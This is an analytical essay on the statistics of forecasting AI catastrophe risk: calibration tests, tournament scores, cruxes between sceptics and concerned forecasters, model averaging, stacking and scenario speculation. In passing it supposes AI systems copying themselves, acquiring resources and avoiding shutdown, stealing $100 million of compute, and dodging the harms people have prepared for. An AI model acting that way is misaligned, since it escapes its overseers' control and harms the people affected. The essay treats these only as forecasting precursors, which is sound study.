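A forecaster can pass Carlsmith's test, expecting her estimate to stay the same on average, and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The only direct way to detect such an error is to compare her forecasts with what happened, which takes many cases when the probabilities are small.

### How many cases a calibration test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each event on a long list of independent events, and an auditor suspects that the true rate is 10%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a forecaster who is right and wants an 80% chance of catching one who is wrong. Those two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations of a normal distribution, and the number of cases needed is roughly

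n = ((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90)) / (0.10 − 0.05))² ≈ 149

With 150 cases, the auditor expects 7 or 8 events if the forecaster is right and 15 if the true rate is double her figure. With 20 cases, he expects one event if she is right and two if the rate is double, and chance easily hides that difference. Telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 8,000 cases by the same formula.

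The questions also have to be independent. If the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 150 questions provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Questions about AI are probably correlated, because a better training method can raise scores on many tests at once.

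In the AI risk debate, the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are so far apart that outcomes from only six independent worlds would be enough to distinguish them. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one of the six would be 82% if the concerned group is right and 0.6% if the sceptics are. But there is only one world, and nobody will score the forecasts if humanity dies out. Anyone who does score extinction forecasts will therefore have only non-events to score them against, so the lowest forecast will always score best.

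### Calibration without a correct model

Even perfect calibration over thousands of cases wouldn't show that a forecaster's model is right. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days if she is allowed to choose her forecasts partly at random.

The forecaster needs the randomness because an opponent who controls the weather could otherwise work out each forecast in advance and make the less expected outcome happen, as in Putnam's argument. If she draws the forecast at random, the opponent may know her method but can't know today's draw.

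One simple method requires no knowledge of meteorology. She chooses from forecasts of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a running total of the error for each. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so somewhere on the scale a forecast that has so far been too low or exactly right sits next to one that has been too high or exactly right. She picks at random between these two, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error. Rain makes the low forecast's error worse and the high one's better, and a dry day does the reverse. On average the two effects nearly cancel, whatever the opponent does. In the long run, her forecasts match the frequencies to within about one percentage point.

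Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. They recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. For rain forecasts, the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it, and the refinement score measures how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast.

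| Forecast | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry days | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The forecaster in the last row is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The forecaster in the middle row is miscalibrated but has found the pattern, and her error is easy to correct. Foster and Hart prove that if we replace each of her forecasts with the frequency of rain on earlier days when she gave the same forecast, her Brier score will improve over a long run by about her whole calibration score. For example, if it has rained on 40% of the days when she said 70%, her next forecast of 70% becomes 40%.

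All these guarantees depend on a long series of forecasts and prompt feedback on each. Someone who assigns a 10% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100 has no earlier catastrophe forecasts to help her correct that estimate. She may have a good record on other questions, but she could be well calibrated on those using a method that requires no knowledge of AI.

### The record on AI questions

Some feedback exists on forecasts of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute scored the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists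 the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
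| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts in 2030, ten and five years late respectively. If the four results were independent, the ratios in the table would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. But language models improved faster than expected at mathematics, exams and reading at the same time, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Any single row favours the experts' forecasts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

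More recent forecasts also look slow. The institute's 2026 expert panel gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. That time horizon had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8. If it kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR found for the years since 2023, it would take another 17 days to reach 3.4 hours.

By contrast, the tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Applying a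 general rule such as "forecasters underestimate new technology" would have improved the participants' AI forecasts but made their climate forecasts worse.

People also revise forecasts before the predicted date, and AI forecasts have moved in both directions. The dates in the AI Impacts surveys moved earlier between 2022 and 2024, while the *AI 2027* forecasters moved theirs later within months of publication. A revision shows that forecasters changed their minds, which is weaker evidence of error than an outcome that contradicts the forecast. *AI 2027* describes superintelligence arriving in 2027, so nobody can check its central prediction yet.

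The experts' advantage on AI does not hold across all 38 resolved tournament questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the evidence that the median beat the no-change rule was weak, and it did not beat the trend rule.

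The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The tournament therefore favored anyone who assumed the world would carry on as before. Its results don't show how well such a person would forecast in a period of major change, which is what the concerned forecasters worry about.

### From short questions to catastrophe

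If the most accurate forecasters on short-term questions also agreed about AI risk, an outsider would have some reason to adopt their figure. To look for this pattern, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

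This result shows that the better short-run forecasters, so far as 38 questions can identify them, don't share a view on catastrophe. It doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions, because showing that would take long-run outcomes. The participants were also so similar in accuracy that the test had little chance of detecting a link between accuracy and views on catastrophe. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a probability of 1% and experts 9%.

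Older evidence covers much shorter periods than the 75 years in dispute, so nobody knows how accurate forecasters remain over that span. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question in the best-known superforecasting project stayed open for 214 days. They also cite a study of slow-moving political variables. On some types of question, experts in that study still beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over periods of two years or less.

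### Looking for questions that would move both sides

When forecasters can't wait for the outcome, they can still ask each other what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 debate to find this out. They chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, had recommended or approved. Because the researchers chose people who disagreed, the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't show how divided opinion is in general.

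The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, participants had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised that person's view, and the pair looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. In a final survey, both sides could list the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

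The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each, and developed four for longer study. For each question, a participant gave the chance that the event happens and the chance of an AI catastrophe if it does. These two figures and her overall estimate fix her estimate for the case where it doesn't happen. For example, someone at 25% who gives an event a 20% chance, and who would drop to 6.2% if it happened, must go to

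(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 = 29.7%

if it doesn't. At least half of each group had a question roughly this informative. By the researchers' measure, such a question is worth 5–10% as much as an oracle who reveals whether AI causes the catastrophe.

Much less of this information would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who were unmoved by theoretical arguments would take such a demonstration seriously, and concerned participants would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. The researchers expect the answer to narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

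Part of the reason is that someone with consistent estimates expects her own estimate to stay the same, on average, after learning the answer to a question. So the answer can be expected to narrow the gap between two people's estimates, measured in percentage points, only if they disagree about how likely each possible answer is.

Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and gives a dangerous finding an 80% chance of appearing. She would raise her estimate to 30% if it appears and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives the finding a 10% chance. He would move to 0.5% if it appears and 0.06% if it doesn't. Their estimates are now 24.9 points apart. The gap would grow to 29.5 points if the finding appears and shrink to 4.9 if it doesn't, so a third party who gives the finding a 50% chance expects a gap of about 17 points. But if the sceptic had also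 given the finding an 80% chance, both forecasters would expect the gap to stay at 24.9 points on average.

The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how far they can expect to move, and the years to 2030 are a small part of the time to 2100. The two groups mostly found different questions informative. The concerned group's most informative questions were about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about each question separately, so they don't know how much several surprising answers together would change anyone's estimate. They also acknowledge that better cruxes may exist.

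Limited convergence is common in projects of this type. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents answered when asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### Agreement about the distant future

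The two groups agreed more closely on some questions than on their headline forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population, and very low well-being among the people alive.

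The two groups disagree much more about the speed of events. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagree about the risk of catastrophe when it is defined precisely. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was still 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

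Quick evidence is therefore scarce. If a sceptic expects the dangerous period to begin centuries from now, a calm 2030 is what she predicted, and even an alarming 2030 would not necessarily mean catastrophe by 2100. The two groups' agreement over a thousand years can't be used to check either group's forecasts, because it concerns a wider set of events and nobody now alive will be able to score it.

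### Agreeing on precursors beforehand

P(doom) has been called non-canonical because it changes from one reasonable framework to another. The remedy proposed with that argument is similar to the search for cruxes. People who disagree should name an observable event that must precede the catastrophe, and agree in advance on which way it would shift their estimates. One suggested event is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own.

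Two people who agree that such a theft of computing power is a necessary precursor to an AI catastrophe could still interpret it in opposite ways, as in the zero-day example. Agreeing in advance on which direction it should move their estimates prevents this, and it also stops them from deciding what a result means after they have seen whose view it supports.

Rivals can agree on which way an event should move their estimates and still disagree about how far. Suppose two sceptics both put catastrophe at 0.1% and agree that the theft must come first. The first gives the theft a 1% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it happens. The second gives 50% and 0.2%. If the theft happens, the first sceptic's estimate rises a hundredfold, to 10%, while the second's only doubles. Both estimates have moved in the agreed direction, but they now differ by a factor of 50. So rivals need to write down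 how far they'll move as well as which way, as the participants in the 2023 study did. They should also look for precursors whose probability they dispute, because precursors whose probability they agree on can't be expected to narrow the gap.

The questions must also be worded precisely. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that when people forecast whether an AI will resist being shut down, for example, they imagine different events that would count as a "yes". A worried forecaster imagines a system holding out against a powerful government, while a calm one imagines a harmless episode that technically meets the criteria. If each has only the imagined event in mind when promising to update, they may not do so when the actual event is different.

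Even a well-chosen precursor is evidence only about paths to catastrophe that include it. If catastrophe could happen without any theft of computing power, years without a theft should reassure people less than the agreement implies.

### 241 language models that agree

When opponents converge, their agreement is informative to the extent that they relied on different evidence. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. That is sensible, but if many forecasters do it, their later agreement reflects fewer independent judgements than it seems to.

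Language models are an extreme case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, querying each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
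| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The 4.6-point spread measures how far the models are from one another, and an error they all share doesn't affect it. It would therefore be a serious mistake to treat the models as 241 independent experts, divide 4.6 by the square root of 241, and conclude that their mean is accurate to within about 0.6 points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 241 would be equivalent to about two independent forecasters under the formula for correlated questions. The answers alone aren't enough to estimate that correlation, because the models could agree equally closely whether they were all right or all wrong in the same way.

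Kauk says the models' answers are not independent judgements. Models learn from overlapping text, which includes published surveys of experts, and developers then adjust how the models respond. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters appear in 18% of the models' explanations. The newer half of the models agreed more closely than the older half, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5, although no outcome was yet known that could have shown which answer was right. Kauk notes that shared training data or similar adjustments could explain the closer agreement.

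Some of the variation is harder to explain by copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the models' ranges. Kauk thinks capable models' estimates may partly reflect information about their own capabilities, but his data don't show this. He suggests checking whether the estimates track measured capabilities, and whether they stay the same in models trained without any published estimates.

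## Allowing for the chance that every model is wrong

The 241 language models could share an error that their agreement hides, and so could the models on an analyst's list. The easiest way for her to allow for this requires only two extra numbers, which she can guess. Harder ways require a record of outcomes, or people who can think of dangers she has missed.

### Correcting for a flawed argument

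Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the total risk is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. This correction could also be wrong, but even someone who is 90% sure that it is should raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

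Ord and colleagues expect the correction to matter mainly for extreme estimates, and say it might move a moderate one from 10% to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how society should handle warnings of disaster, describes the claimed probabilities of AI disaster as very far from tiny. The correction can still matter for AI, because the 10.001% figure is based on flaws being rare, and moderate estimates can change a lot when a flaw is fairly likely.

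| Model's estimate | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.37% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 50% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 2% | 36% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% | 59% |

The analyst has to get the number in the third column from somewhere other than the model, because it applies only when the model has failed. Ord and colleagues consider it the hardest part of the formula to estimate. If she refuses to guess, she can say only that the risk in the first three rows is between 0.36% and 10.36%.

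Retraction rates give some evidence about the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower limit, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They also suggest estimating separately the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct.

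Each part has failed before. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test understood the physics but left lithium-7's contribution out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

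An analyst forecasting AI progress could do the same exercise. She might be 80% confident that time horizons measure the ability she cares about, 70% confident that exponential growth is a good enough model if they do, and 95% confident that her code is correct. The product is 53%, which leaves a 47% chance of a flaw, far above one in a thousand. Mistakes have already occurred in this field. METR had to fix an error in its statistical fit, and one growth curve in the *AI 2027* forecast gave no meaningful horizon after 45 months.

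Supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments reduces the chance that a flaw undermines it. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for doing this. The first argument was that, on theoretical grounds, any black holes the collider made would evaporate. The second was that black holes that failed to evaporate would also be unable to shed their electric charge, which would make them harmless. The third was that if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1%. By contrast, the eleven AI risk models that Bates found all used Carlsmith's chain of steps, so a fault in the chain would affect them all.

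The correction applies to a model's output. A forecaster who has already adjusted her own estimate because her reasoning might be wrong would count the same doubt twice if she also applied the correction.

### Averaging over the models on the list

The correction puts every alternative to the model into a single guessed number. If the analyst can describe some of the alternatives, she can calculate with them. Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of several models:

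P(event|y) = Σₖ P(event|Mₖ, y) × P(Mₖ|y)

Here y is the data, and each model's weight is its posterior probability. Weighting the models this way avoids relying on just one when several fit the data about equally well. The analyst still has to choose which models to include and the prior for each.

The method works well if one of the listed models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call it flawed in the M-open case, where none of the listed models is true and nobody can write down the true one. Forecasts of AI risk almost certainly fall into this case. Berk's theorem implies that the weights then usually concentrate on whichever wrong model fits least badly.

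Suppose two models forecast whether each new AI system will set a record on a certain test. One always gives a 90% chance, the other always gives 20%, and the analyst starts with even odds between them. Of the next 100 systems, 60 set a record. Each record multiplies the odds for the 90% model by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each failure divides them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. The final odds are

4.5⁶⁰ / 8⁴⁰ ≈ 1,170 to 1

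so the 90% model gets 99.9% of the weight. The averaged forecast for the next system is 90%, although only 60% of systems have set records. If 56 systems had set records instead of 60, the 20% model would have had 99.9% of the weight and the forecast would have been 20%.

The weights also depend on choices that barely affect a model's own predictions. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1. A prior with a spread of 10 is already nearly flat over that range, so widening it to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the estimate. But widening it cuts the model's weight by a factor of about 10 or 100, because most of the prior now covers values that predict the data badly. An analyst who adds a parameter for accelerating AI progress could therefore make the accelerating model look implausible just by giving that parameter a very wide prior.

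### Discounting the data

One way to slow the pile-up is to give each observation less force. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior:

weight of Mₖ ∝ P(Mₖ) × P(y|Mₖ)^η

Statisticians call this a tempered likelihood. With η = 0.1, 100 observations count as 10. In the example with 60 records, the odds of 1,170 to 1 become about 2 to 1, and the averaged forecast falls from 90% to 67%.

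Tempering with a fixed η delays false confidence but doesn't prevent it. After 1,000 systems and 600 records, the discounted odds are back at 1,170 to 1. If one of the models is right, the analyst also needs ten times as much data to find out which. In 2017 the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed choosing η by how well different values would have predicted the data as they arrived. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but it requires a series of outcomes. Without one, the analyst has to choose η by judgement, though the choice is sometimes easy to defend. For example, nearly identical safety tests should count as only a few observations whether or not the models are wrong.

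### Stacking

Stacking abandons the question of which model is true and looks for the weights that would have predicted best. Earlier versions combined single-number predictions. Yao and colleagues extended the method to whole probability distributions, choosing weights w₁, w₂ and so on to maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) )

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. The term y₋ᵢ means all the data except observation i. The analyst fits each model without that observation, notes the probability it gives to what was observed, and repeats this for every observation. She then finds the mixture with the best average log score. Leaving out each observation in turn stops a model from earning weight by memorising the answers.

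The two record-forecasting models have no parameters to fit, so leaving out an observation doesn't change their forecasts. When 60 of 100 systems set records, stacking gives the 90% model a weight of 57% and the 20% model a weight of 43%, for a combined forecast of 60%. The table below compares the three methods' forecasts for the next system.

| Records among 100 systems | Model averaging | Tempered averaging, η = 0.1 | Stacking |
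|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 20% | 43% | 56% |
| 58 | 53% | 55% | 58% |
| 60 | 90% | 67% | 60% |

Stacking works well in this example because the true rate lies between the two forecasts. If 95 of the 100 systems had set records, the best mixture would still have given only 90%. More generally, a weighted sum of distributions can't reproduce every process, a limit that Yao and colleagues acknowledge and Yoo (2018) repeats in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. For example, if developing a dangerous AI system takes five years and deploying it widely takes another three, no mixture of a five-year model and a three-year model gives the eight-year total. Even so, *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023), a review of prediction methods, reports evidence that stacking can be more robust than model averaging.

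For AI catastrophe, the larger problem is that the only outcomes available to score are years without a catastrophe, and stacking handles those badly. Take the two models from the example of the worried and calm forecasters, which give a 50% and a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years. After one year without a catastrophe, stacking puts all the weight on the 1% model, because any weight on the 50% model would have lowered the score. Model averaging shifts the weights much less, because one such year favours the 1% model by only 1.007 to 1.

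Stacking is more useful for forecasts of AI capabilities, because these can be checked against outcomes. But leaving out one measurement from the middle of a trend tests whether a model can fill a gap between known points, and a forecaster needs to know whether it can predict beyond them. A better test is to fit each model to the early data and score it on the later data. Even then, the scores may be a poor guide to the distant future. Steady doubling and an S-shaped curve can give almost the same horizon after one year and differ fivefold after four, so the long-range forecast would depend on weights that the first year's scores hardly determine.

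### Rejecting the whole list

All these methods produce an answer however bad the analyst's models are. To check whether she should use the models, she can simulate data from each fitted model and compare the simulations with what happened. She draws parameter values from the posterior, generates an artificial data set as large as the real one, and calculates some feature of it, such as how many values set a new record. After thousands of repetitions, she checks whether the real number falls within the usual range of the simulated ones.

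In the example, fewer than one in 100 trillion simulations from the 90% model would produce 60 or fewer records in 100 systems, and 60 or more would be even rarer under the 20% model. The check therefore rejects both models, although model averaging gave one of them 99.9% of the weight. Like the graphs in Gelman and Shalizi's voting study, the check is separate from updating and needs no rival model. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) recommends such checks alongside stacking, because conclusions from a model that predicts the observed data badly are hard to trust.

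A failed check doesn't supply a better model. Yao and colleagues would ideally build a larger model that contains the separate models as special cases. That is easy here, because the analyst can treat the chance of a record as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. Updating on 60 records in 100 systems then gives a forecast of 59.8%. Building a larger model usually takes much more thought and computation, so Yao and colleagues offer stacking as a simpler tool for analysts who already have several fitted models.

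Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one, because the analyst chooses which feature to compare. A model that gives every system a 60% chance of setting a record would pass a test on the total number of records. It could still fail a test on their order if the records came in long runs, for instance because one company's systems set most of them.

Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model of catastrophes by looking at what it implies about smaller, more common disasters. Suppose an AI risk model implies an average of eight serious accidents a year, but investigators find only one. If accidents occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none would be only 0.3%, so something in the model is probably wrong. But a modeller could lower the accident rate and leave the catastrophe risk unchanged. The check therefore tests the catastrophe estimate only if the model links the two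 for reasons that experts accept.

### Several models of AI risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, also proposes checking parts of a model. It mentions experiments that measure how much novice hackers benefit from access to an AI system. Researchers can compare the results with the figure for that step in a model of cyberattacks, even though nobody can test the whole model.

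The workshop leaned towards keeping many risk models rather than trying to build a single correct one. One reason is that different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether an AI system crosses a danger threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, whereas someone choosing between safeguards needs one that traces how each safeguard works. Another reason is that we don't know which model structure is right. Jackson and colleagues argue that we should trust results more when models built on different assumptions give similar ones, and that when the results differ, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Models can also give different estimates of a risk but support the same decision. For example, one model might predict that safeguard A cuts annual damage from $20 billion to $10 billion and safeguard B cuts it to $15 billion, while another predicts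 that A cuts it from $1 billion to $400 million and B cuts it to $700 million, so A is the better choice under either model.

Jackson and colleagues compare this approach to weather forecasting, where model averaging has given calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts. The comparison supports running several models, but it gives little reason to trust their average. A weather service finds out every day whether it rained, so it can quickly learn how much weight to give each model. One year of daily forecasts for a single town gives 365 outcomes, more than twice the 150 independent cases needed to tell a 5% rate from a 10% rate. Successive days are not independent, but the service also has data from many towns. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk models can't be tested this way, because the catastrophes haven't occurred and the near misses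 are poorly documented.

Without observed outcomes to update them, the weights in a model average stay where the analyst set them. Suppose three models put the risk at 0.1%, 5% and 25%. Equal weights give 10%, but weights of 80%, 15% and 5% give 2.1%, and there is no forecasting record to show which weighting is better. The spread from 0.1% to 25% shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of model, but readers should not treat it as a calibrated range, because the true risk could lie outside it.

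Models can also give similar results because they share a mistake. Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware evade detection. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and few modellers have the data to estimate that many relationships. Averaging several models that all assume independence does not correct this error.

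The workshop's participants raised another error that models are likely to share, which is leaving out some of the ways an AI system might cause harm. Nobody can model them all, so modellers add up the risk from a few chosen scenarios. Many existing estimates may therefore be lower limits on the risk. Such estimates are acceptable for comparing safeguards, but using them to declare a system safe is dangerous.

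### Adding scenarios nobody has thought of

*Dark Speculation* sets out a routine for finding some of the missing scenarios. The routine was inspired by an American terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack had happened, but the detail let insurers work out which policies they would have to pay out on.

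The proposal divides catastrophic events into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. In each round, one group writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, which moves an event from unimagined to imagined. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do. The organisers add the result to the losses expected from events that have already happened, publish the total, and start again with a new story. Ignoring small everyday losses, the estimate is

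expected loss per year = Σ λₒ × ξₒ + Σ λᵢ × ξᵢ

The first sum covers observed kinds of event and the second covers imagined ones. For observed events, λ is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and ξ is their average damage. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both numbers.

Suppose AI accidents have happened four times in ten years and caused $50 million of damage each time, an average of $20 million a year. Underwriters also imagine an AI system disabling a power grid, and estimate a 1% annual chance of this happening and $10 billion of damage if it does. That adds an expected $100 million a year, for a total of $120 million. An analyst who relies on history alone would report $20 million. If she made a rough allowance for the grid scenario by adding a quarter of its expected annual loss, she would report $45 million, which is $75 million less than the underwriters'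 total.

The paper calls this shortfall her bias, but measures it against the new estimate, not the truth. If the real annual chance of the grid failure is 0.1%, the true expected loss is $30 million. The estimate from history alone is then $10 million too low, and the speculative estimate is $90 million too high. More generally, if history leaves a scenario out completely, adding it brings the total closer to the truth only when the underwriters' figure for it is less than twice the correct one (assuming the rest of the total is right). The paper's claim that even biased speculation beats none as long as it produces new scenarios is therefore too strong, at least for the accuracy of the total, since few people can estimate the frequency of an unprecedented disaster to within a factor of two.

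The result in favour of speculation therefore depends on assumptions about the underwriters. The model assumes that their errors about damage average out to zero, and that nobody can produce a better estimate than theirs without speculating systematically. It also assumes that catastrophes arrive at a steady random rate, so one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely. The paper concedes that real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new exploit, and that damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets.

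The paper also considers the danger that a frightening story with an exaggerated probability could push the total past the point at which a regulator bans a technology. Because the underwriters are separate from the writers, they can give a dramatic story a very low probability. This works only if they become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, which the paper assumes without explaining how it would happen. Underwriters who price car bombs can consult data on explosions and property values, but for human extinction they would have to make the same unsupported judgements as everyone else.

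The method does not cover events that nobody has imagined, however many rounds are completed. The paper leaves those events out of its estimate and warns that people who speculate a great deal may become overconfident about how little they have missed. Analysts who use the method therefore still need the correction by Ord and colleagues, although a longer list of scenarios should reduce the amount of risk they have to guess.

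Unlike the weather, an AI system might also react to the list. A system trying to cause harm could avoid the methods people had prepared for and look for one they had not imagined. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, but that would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

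## Reporting a range instead of one number

An analyst who can't justify any particular set of weights for her models can report a range instead. Imprecise probability, the theory of such ranges, replaces a single number with a set or interval of probabilities. Some philosophers consider this a natural way to avoid the problems of single numbers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*.

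The worried forecaster gave a weight of 90% to the high-risk model, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and the calm forecaster gave it 10%. Both gave the rest to the low-risk model, which puts the chance at 1%. Suppose an analyst finds both weights, and every weight between them, reasonable. She treats each weight as a separate prior, updates it by Bayes' theorem, and reports the lowest and highest resulting chances of catastrophe. Before updating, her range is 6% to 45%. Evidence that favours the high-risk model by 81 to 1 narrows it to between 45% and 49.9%.

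A forecaster's probability range can be understood through the bets she would accept. If she gives a single probability, she has one fair price for a bet. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains that in imprecise probability, she has a highest price at which she would buy and a lowest price at which she would sell. Suppose a ticket is worth $100 if some AI milestone is reached, and her range for that milestone is 20% to 40%. She would buy the ticket for up to $20, sell it for $40 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

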